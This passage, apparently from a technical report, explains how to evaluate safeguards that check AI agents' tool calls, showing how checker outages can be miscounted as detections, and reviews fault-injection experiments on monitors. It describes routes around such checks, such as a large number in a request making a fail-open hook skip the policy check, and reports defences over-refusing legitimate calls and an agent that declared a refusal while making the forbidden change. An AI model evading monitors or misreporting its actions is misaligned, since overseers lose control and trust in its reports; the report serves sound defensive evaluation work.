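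An evaluator who has recorded the length of each conversation can correct this by grouping attacks by length, calculating the rate for each group, and weighting it by the group's share of all attacks. The correction works only if verdicts are missing at random within each group. It won't help when an attacker causes the failure, because the evaluator has no comparable attacks with verdicts.

Comparing coverage across groups, such as long and short conversations or different types of attack, is a useful check on whether excluding missing verdicts is fair. Equal coverage does not prove that it is, though, because the relevant feature may be one that nobody recorded.

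### Bounds for the unchecked attacks

An evaluator who does not know why verdicts are missing can still report bounds on the detection rate. In the example, the checker would have caught between 56% and 76% of the attacks if it had judged them all, depending on how many of the 200 unjudged attacks it would have flagged. A team that counts default denials as catches reports the upper bound as if it had measured that rate.

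A 95% confidence interval does not account for missing verdicts. For 560 flags among 800 judged attacks, the interval runs from about 67% to 73%. This range reflects only the sampling error from testing 800 attacks instead of a much larger number of similar ones. The 200 attacks without verdicts might differ from the judged ones, and in the example with long conversations, the correct rate of 64% falls outside the interval.

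More data would narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate. With 10,000 attacks and the same 20% of verdicts missing, the interval would run from 69% to 71%, but the bounds would still be 56% and 76%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result for estimates of how reliable a group of AI agents is. If the statistical model is based on a wrong assumption about how the agents' failures are connected, extra data narrows the interval around the wrong value, and the mistake can't be detected from the interval.

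An evaluator can combine the two kinds of uncertainty by taking the lower end of the interval around 56% and the upper end of the interval around 76%. That gives a range of about 53% to 79%, which is appropriately wide for a test in which one attack in five went unjudged.

The best way to narrow the bounds is to obtain some of the missing verdicts. Suppose the team runs the 200 attacks again after the outage, and the checker flags 90, clears 90 and fails on 20. Full checking would then have caught 650 to 670 attacks, or 65% to 67%. These later verdicts belong in the estimate of the checker's ability, but they do not change the detection yield of the original run, because nobody received an alert about those 200 attacks during it.

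The same method gives bounds of 1.6% and 21.6% for the false-positive rate. Few teams would believe the upper bound, because it assumes that the checker would have flagged every harmless case it did not judge. Teams that reject this assumption should also hesitate to assume that the checker would have flagged every attack it did not judge.

### Checkers that decline to answer

Some classifiers leave cases unanswered on purpose, for example by returning a verdict only when a case's score is clearly high or clearly low. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and judge it by both coverage (the share of cases the classifier answers) and the error rate on those cases. A classifier can usually lower its error rate by answering only the easier cases, so an error rate means little without the coverage. To compare two classifiers fairly,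 an evaluator should measure their error rates at the same coverage or plot error against coverage for both.

The bladder cancer study shows how much information the second number can add. Excluding technical failures, 111 scans (15%) were valid but inconclusive. The scan was right in 99% of the remaining cases. Shinkins and colleagues describe two figures that can reveal such an exclusion. "Test yield" is the share of results that the accuracy figure covers, here 85%. "Effectiveness" is the share of all results, including inconclusive ones, that were correct, here 84%.

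Counting the inconclusive scans as positive made sense for the patients, who would need a more invasive examination anyway. But it raised sensitivity only from 94% to 95%, while the share of positive results that were correct fell from 99% to 58%. A fail-closed safeguard treats uncertain cases the same way, and an evaluator who looks only at the catch rate will not see the false positives this adds.

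When a classifier can decline to answer, the resulting missing verdicts are almost never missing at random, because it declines the cases that are hard for it. The checker in the example would catch 64% of all attacks if it had to answer every time. If it could decline the 200 long attacks it never judged, its detection rate among checked cases would rise to 70%, but its detection yield would fall to 56%. The log should therefore list "declined to answer" as a separate cause, so that nobody excludes these cases along with the timeouts.

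### Refusals of legitimate work

A safeguard can improve almost any security score by refusing more. In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both security and refusals for five defences that control which tools an AI agent may use. Their software, also called Ajar, builds on the 97 harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. For each task, it generates tool calls that the task does not need and checks whether the defence would allow them, even if no agent proposed them.

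*Over-privilege leakage* is the share of these unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by how much harm each could do. An irreversible payment to a third party counts 27 times as much as an unnecessary read of the user's own files. Ajar also includes 1,432 calls that the tasks permit, and *over-restriction* is the share of those that the defence refuses.

The table gives results for four of the defences when Claude Sonnet 5 makes their decisions. An attack is "admitted" if the defence would allow every call the attack depends on.

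| Defence | Attacks admitted, of 609 | Leakage | Over-restriction | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 16 | 9.0% | 41.5% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 25 | 8.1% | 8.8% | −11.3 points |
| Progent | 34 | 10.3% | 22.7% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 46 | 11.1% | 30.9% | −35.1 points |

CaMeL is the best of the four when only attacks are counted, but it refuses nearly five times as many legitimate calls as Permission Assistant. Sharma and colleagues conclude that part of its strictness comes from refusing work it should have allowed. They also scored a baseline that denies every call, which admits no attacks and has no leakage but completes no tasks. A fail-closed safeguard with a permanently broken checker would get the same scores.

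The share of legitimate actions a safeguard refuses does not predict how many tasks fail. Progent refused 22.7% of the legitimate calls, yet the agent completed as many tasks as it did without Progent, whereas AC4A's refusals lowered task completion by 35 points. A refusal may waste a single step or make the whole task fail, depending on where it occurs. A report on an agent's safeguard should therefore give the share of legitimate actions refused and the share of harmless tasks completed with and without the safeguard.

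Ajar accepts only "allow" or "deny" from a defence, so an outage in a fail-closed defence would look like strictness. If Permission Assistant lost 20% of its verdicts at random and failed closed, its leakage would fall from 8.1% to about 6.5%, making it seem safer. Its over-restriction would rise from 8.8% to about 27%, and only that change would suggest a fault.

The fifth defence, Claude Code's auto mode, shows how to compare results when some cases are missing. Sharma and colleagues could test its classifier only by having an agent propose each call, which the agent did not always do. The calls it never proposed leave a gap in the results, but they are different from no-verdict cases.

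Auto mode admitted 74 of the 581 attacks in its results. Depending on how the 28 missing attacks are counted, it admitted between 74 and 102 of the full 609, more than any of the other four defences in either case. Sharma and colleagues also recalculated every defence's over-restriction rate on the 316 legitimate calls for which they had auto mode's answers. Auto mode refused between 1.3% and 2.5% of them, compared with 5.4% for Permission Assistant and 32.3% for CaMeL. Both rates are needed to see that auto mode was the most permissive of the five defences on attacks and legitimate calls alike.

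These scores depend on which calls count as legitimate. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed the labels of 27% of the calls in the test, and Ajar's rules determined the rest. Some "unneeded" calls are harmless, such as checking an account balance, so leakage is a broader measure than missed attacks.

### A model report

Shinkins and colleagues warn that readers may ignore unfamiliar statistics and look only at popular ones. Coverage should therefore appear in the same sentence as the detection rate, including in the abstract: "The checker judged 80% of the attacks and flagged 70% of those." The report should also state whether the safeguard fails open or closed, and whether the rates count attempts or cases.

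If a test set contains 800 variations of 40 attacks, treating them as 800 independent tests would make the confidence interval too narrow. Sharma and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single calls, because one error in a defence's policy can affect every call in a task.

The table below fills in a report for the worked example, with a fail-closed safeguard, no retries, and hypothetical causes for the missing verdicts. Coverage is 80% in both columns, but 5% of the attacks got unreadable replies, compared with only 1% of the harmless cases. An evaluator who sees that difference should find out whether some attacks are breaking the checker before leaving those cases out of any rate.

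| | Attacks | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for checking | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 560 | 160 |
| Cleared | 240 | 7,840 |
| No verdict: timeout | 150 | 1,900 |
| No verdict: unreadable reply | 50 | 100 |
| Verdict coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged, as a share of checked cases (95% interval) | 70% (67% to 73%) | 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| Flagged, as a share of all cases | 56% | 1.6% |
| Bounds if the checker had judged every case | 56% to 76% | 1.6% to 21.6% |
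| Denied by default | 20% | 20% |
| Stopped for any reason | 76% | 21.6% |

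## How can an evaluator test that outages are not scored as catches?

The simplest test is to run the evaluation with the checker switched off. A checker that is off cannot detect anything, so any reported detections must be default denials or refusals by some other component. The evaluator can then break the checker in smaller ways and compare each rate with its expected value.

### Run the test with the checker off

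An evaluator can stop the checker and send the 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless cases from the earlier example. A fail-closed safeguard should deny all 11,000, and the report should show no detections. If it shows a 100% catch rate for attacks, it is counting outages as catches. A 100% false-positive rate is the same mistake applied to the harmless cases.

A fail-open safeguard should let all 11,000 cases through unless another layer stops them. The evaluator should then look for unchecked cases that the report wrongly lists as clean.

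For this control, it is better to stop the checker's process or block its network address than to use a setting that disables checking. The enforcement point has to call the checker and get no usable answer, but such a setting may make the software skip the check, as happens with the requests in Envoy's "disabled" counter.

The same run can reveal actions that never go to the checker. If a command runs while a fail-closed safeguard's checker is down, either the command bypasses the enforcement point or it is exempt, as read-only actions are in Claude Code. *guardscope* (2026) describes a more direct measurement, which compares the actions a control evaluated with the operating system kernel's record of what ran. Most of the designs it examines would miss paths such as background processes and jobs handed to a scheduler.

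A detection metric that is stuck at zero would also pass this control. So the evaluator also needs a run in which the checker is working and the inputs include attacks it is known to flag.

### Break the checker in smaller ways

Most outages are partial. To imitate one, an evaluator can place a small program between the enforcement point and the checker and make a random 20% of requests fail. With a fail-closed safeguard, no retries and the same checker as before, the rates should be:

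| Rate | Checker working | 20% of requests fail | Checker off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict coverage | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Detection rate among checked cases | 70% | 70% | Undefined |
| Detection yield | 70% | 56% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | Undefined |
| Attacks stopped for any reason | 70% | 76% | 100% |
| Harmless cases stopped for any reason | 2% | 21.6% | 100% |

The detection rate may vary by a few points by chance, since the checker judges only 800 attacks in the middle column. But if a reported catch rate keeps rising as the evaluator breaks more of the checks, it includes default denials.

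Slow replies should not affect these rates until they exceed the time limit. If the enforcement point waits two seconds, a one-second delay should only slow the agent down, while a three-second delay should give the same rates as a checker that is off. A "deny" that arrives after three seconds is still a no-verdict case, because the enforcement point had already refused by default.

A denial can rest on a verdict only if the verdict came first. *SSCBench* (2026) makes a similar point with a booking tool that reports success without changing a reservation, after which the agent tells the user that the flight has changed. The agent's statement is evidence that it ignored a contradiction only if it had already seen the unchanged reservation.

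To test how unreadable replies are scored, the evaluator can truncate real replies, starting with some that allowed harmless cases. If the report counts a truncated "allow" as a detection, the counting is clearly wrong.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults at the boundaries between agents and the resources they use, including guardrail checks. The faults include delays, errors, corrupted replies and overridden guardrail verdicts. Overriding verdicts is a useful comparison because it makes them wrong without causing an outage. Changing a tenth of the "deny" verdicts on attacks to "allow" should lower a 70% detection rate to 63% and leave coverage at 100%.

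The evaluator also has to confirm that each fault took effect. Otherwise the checker may have worked normally, and the trial would not have tested how the report scores an outage. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected ten classes of fault into an agent's tool calls on a Windows and a Linux machine. In 500 trials on each machine, the software kept no direct proof that a response was lost or delayed, so Xu recorded those faults as unknown. Xu then ran new trials and saved a receipt for each fault. The receipts confirmed all 500 faults on Linux, but one Windows trial produced no result and remained missing.

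The label "fail-closed" can also mislead, because a test that uses it may not involve an outage. Xu's "fail-closed" configuration stopped all 100 actions that had invalid authority, and the "fail-open" one let all 100 through. The refusals were verdicts in this report's terms, because the software had examined the authority and rejected it, so they are not evidence of how the system handles outages.

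### A decision service under 13 kinds of fault

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested what happens when the services behind Oathpost fail. Shaw built this checker to decide whether an AI agent's tool calls may run. Its decision service compares each call with written rules, logs the decision in a database, and only then answers. If it cannot complete these steps, it usually returns a "service unavailable" error (HTTP 503) instead of a decision.

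Oathpost's client library is the enforcement point, and its fail mode can be "closed" or "open_with_alert". The default is "open_with_alert", even for agents whose rules the operator wants to enforce. This mode also saves a marker showing that the call received no decision.

This design can deny by default when the rules are working and only the record-keeping has failed. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which runs agents in small virtual machines, has a similar rule. If the service that signs its records stops responding, the software refuses every later decision. It also saves an explicit gap record when some kinds of records are lost.

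Shaw stopped, crashed and froze the database, cut the network connection to it in two ways, slowed it by two amounts, and filled the storage for the log. The other faults were a crash of the decision service itself, and a crash and a freeze of both the policy engine and the cache. Each of the 13 faults had five runs of 75 seconds, and five more runs had no fault, for 70 runs in total. Clients sent about 30 requests per second:

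| What the client received | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 80.2% |
| "Service unavailable" | 29,166 | 18.7% |
| No answer | 1,668 | 1.1% |
| Total | 155,946 | 100% |

Shaw chose the faults and how long they lasted, so these shares do not show how often outages occur naturally. Most faults lasted 20 seconds of a 75-second run (27%), and 21% of requests in the runs with a fault received no decision.

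In the runs without a fault, all 11,139 requests received a decision, so the load alone did not cause the failures. An evaluator needs this baseline because sending test cases too quickly can cause an outage. In a separate test, Oathpost began turning requests away when they arrived at about 80 per second.

Half of the requests in the fault runs followed the rules and half broke them. The rule-breaking requests came from a role in observe mode, in which Oathpost records a violation but lets the call run, so the decision service never told a client to stop a call. If every client had failed closed, they would have refused at least 30,834 requests, none of them in response to a deny verdict.

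While the database was down after a crash, 93% of the rule-breaking requests and 90% of the valid requests received no decision. If clients fail closed and deny these requests, the 93% could be mistaken for a high catch rate.

An outage can also look as if it distinguishes valid requests from rule-breaking ones. Oathpost keeps counts of recent calls in its cache, and after the cache crashed, 94% of valid requests went without a decision, compared with 22% of rule-breaking ones. The difference came from the settings, because the valid requests came from a fail-closed role, while the service decides requests from an observing role even without the counts.

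In the runs with a cache fault, the service marked some rules as "not evaluated" in 2,118 decisions. If coverage were measured only by whether the service returned a decision, these requests would count as fully checked.

A small delay can cause a large outage. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the decision service and the database, only 12% of the requests sent during the fault received a decision. Saving one record takes several round trips, and other requests from the same customer must wait for the save to finish.

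### When the log and the outcome differ

Oathpost's log is a hash chain, in which each record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Changing or removing an earlier record breaks the chain, but losing the newest records only shortens it, so it still passes verification.

Shaw therefore wrote a separate program that compares the log with the clients' own records. Every request has a unique identifier, and the client saves the answer it received. After each run, the program checks that every returned decision is in the log exactly once with the same outcome, that no request has two decision records, and that every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent. It found no violations in the 70 runs.

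To check that the comparison program could find a loss, Shaw changed the database so that it confirmed each save before writing the record to disk. Shaw then crashed it in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven. The program found the losses, although every log still passed verification.

A crash could erase a real "deny" from the log after the client had acted on it. An analyst who used only the log would leave that detection out of the count, and one who compared the log with the client's list of refusals might mistake the detection for a default denial.

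The opposite mismatch was more common in the main experiment. The log held decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer and for one that got a "service unavailable" error. Another 4,548 decisions reached the client after the library's two-second limit, when the library would already have applied its fail mode. Counting decisions in the log gives a verdict coverage of 80.4%, but decisions arrived in time to be used for only 77.3% of requests.

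Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the real client library, with three of the faults and without any. The library refused 364 calls from the fail-closed role. All of them were default denials, though the log contained an "allow" for one. No call from that role ran without a recorded "allow".

During the cache crash, 65 calls from the observing role appeared twice in the evidence. The library had stopped waiting for a verdict, run the call and saved a marker, and the service then recorded a decision on the same call. Adding the two sets of records would count those calls twice, so an evaluator should match them by identifier and use the client's record to decide whether a verdict arrived in time.

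### A correct refusal for the wrong reason

A fault can also stop a request before it reaches the checker. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) compared four places where Oathpost can intercept an action: a library inside the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a web proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four use the same decision service, so the same request should get the same answer.

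It did in all 1,865 comparisons that Shaw could make in each full run. The exceptions were five test cases with very large whole numbers, on which the hook never consulted the decision service. Before asking for a decision, the hook measures the request's size with a software package that rejects whole numbers of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook treats the resulting error as a sign that the whole request is too large.

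Shaw then tested the hook alone, using a stand-in decision service that would deny every call:

| Number in the request | Fail mode | Service consulted? | Answer to the coding agent | What the hook counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 2<sup>53</sup> | Either | Yes | Deny | One decision and one refusal |
| 2<sup>53</sup> | Closed | No | Deny | One refusal |
| 2<sup>53</sup> | Open | No | None | One evidence gap |

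The rule in these cases limited the number to 100, so refusing the call was correct. An evaluator who scores only outcomes would count the fail-closed refusal as a catch. But the recorded reason was "argument_too_large", and the hook would also have refused a harmless call with a large number in a field that has no limit. An evaluator could expose the fault by adding such a call to the test or checking the reason for each denial.

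With the fail-open setting, the hook returned no verdict, and the coding agent's own permission system determined whether the call ran. An attacker who can influence an agent's requests could therefore avoid Oathpost's check by adding a large number to one.

The evidence-gap counter recorded the missing decision only in the fail-open session. In the fail-closed session, the same fault produced an ordinary refusal, and the counter recorded no gap. A gap count of zero therefore doesn't prove that the checker judged every call. An operator also has to look for refusals without a matching decision record.

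Shaw's automatically generated cases revealed the fault, which the hand-written ones had missed because none contained such a large number. Many cases could not go through every interception point. For example, the test set-up for the hook could not carry 77% of them. Shaw reported these as "not expressible" instead of counting them as agreement.

A verdict can also be about the wrong request. When Shaw removed the arguments from requests on their way to the decision service, comparing answers revealed the loss in only 120 of 217 cases. The test software found the other 97 only by comparing the request the service received with the original. A denial should count as a detection only if the service received the action that the agent proposed.

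Bugs in the checker can also cause missing verdicts. Oathpost evaluates its rules with two separate engines and returns no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines' code, one at a time. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 made the engines disagree on at least one test case. In a fail-closed safeguard, such a bug would show up as more blocked actions.

### Keep failed cases without giving credit for them

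An evaluator also has to decide what to do when a system cannot confirm that its protection works. Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, faced this question in an experiment on a system for authorizing agents' actions. It tested whether guards covered every route by which a request could change data. Wang used eight configurations, five scenarios and three ways of placing the guards, and ran each combination three times, for 360 trials:

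| Configuration | Trials | Unauthorized changes |
|---|---|---|
| Guards covered every route | 135 | 0 |
| The system refused to deploy because coverage was missing or unknown | 180 | 180 |
| The system wrongly reported full coverage | 45 | 45 |

Wang ran the test requests even after a refusal to deploy, to see what would happen if somebody ignored the refusal. The refusals were correct warnings, but Wang did not count them as stopped attacks. Counting them as protection would have given a success rate of 88%, although the guards covered every route in only 38% of trials. In the 45 trials that falsely reported full coverage, the system had an incomplete list of routes and could not discover the missing one.

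Wang treated failures of the test software similarly. In a separate load test, the software could handle only eight requests at a time and turned away 541 of 15,360. Wang kept the rejected requests in the total as capacity refusals.

Timeouts need explicit rules too. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 workplace tasks over 2,128 runs and measured damage by comparing the database before and after each run. There was no safeguard to score, but the rules would suit a safeguard test:

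| What timed out | Time limit | How Khurdi treated it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the agent called | 30 seconds | A failed tool call, after which the run continued |
| A query to check whether the task succeeded | 30 seconds | A failed check, never a pass |
| The copy of the database needed to measure damage | 60 seconds | No verdict on the run, and an error for the whole batch |

In Khurdi's study, a run that ended in an error after doing damage counted as damage. A run that ended in an error without doing damage counted as harmless in the main rate and as damage in a separate upper bound. On one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 did no damage in 16 runs, but six of them ended in errors, so its damage rate was 0% with an upper bound of 38%. Khurdi planned to rerun any group with more than 20% errors. Three groups, including this one, exceeded that limit, and Khurdi disclosed that they were not rerun.

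A stalled agent did not get credit for refusing, because a run counted as a refusal only if the agent stated the refusal on a marked line and left the database free of unauthorized changes. In 12 of 16 runs of one task, Llama 3.3 70B declared a refusal and made the forbidden change anyway.

Khurdi also found two ways the test software could hide an outage. In one, the list of tools could fail to load, leaving the agent with no tools, and the run would look as if the model had harmlessly done nothing. The software now stops with an error if the list is empty.

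The benchmark's original software also retried tasks after errors, up to five attempts in total, and kept only the last attempt. Khurdi switched this off. If a checker independently failed on 20% of attempts, five tries would leave only about 3 in 10,000 cases without a verdict, so the report would show almost perfect coverage despite the frequent failures.

### Limits of these experiments

Both of Shaw's experiments ran on a single laptop, Xu used two separate machines, and Wang's test of the guards used local processes and databases. The delays and recovery times may therefore be very different in a large service, but the counting rules should transfer more easily because they do not depend on speed.

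Shaw wrote the faults and injected one kind at a time, usually with a clear start and end, while a real outage may come and go or affect several services at once. Most of the 125,112 decisions without a violation were made while nothing was failing, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Shaw says it is fairer to count fault events, and most kinds of fault had only five.

Injected faults usually affect requests regardless of their content, whereas failures caused by overlong conversations or safety filters depend on it. An evaluator should therefore include cases that make the checker fail in these ways without an injected fault.

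Shaw, Xu and Wang all tested their own systems. Shaw wrote Oathpost, the faults and the comparison program. An outside tester might choose faults that the developer had not considered. The weakened database tested only whether the comparison program could find missing decisions, not whether it would notice duplicate records or records without a request.

None of these experiments measured how much an outage inflates a real detection rate. In Shaw's fault runs, the decision service never issued a denial for the client to enforce. Measuring this would require labelled attacks and harmless cases, a checker that denies some of them, and a fault that interrupts the checker partway through.
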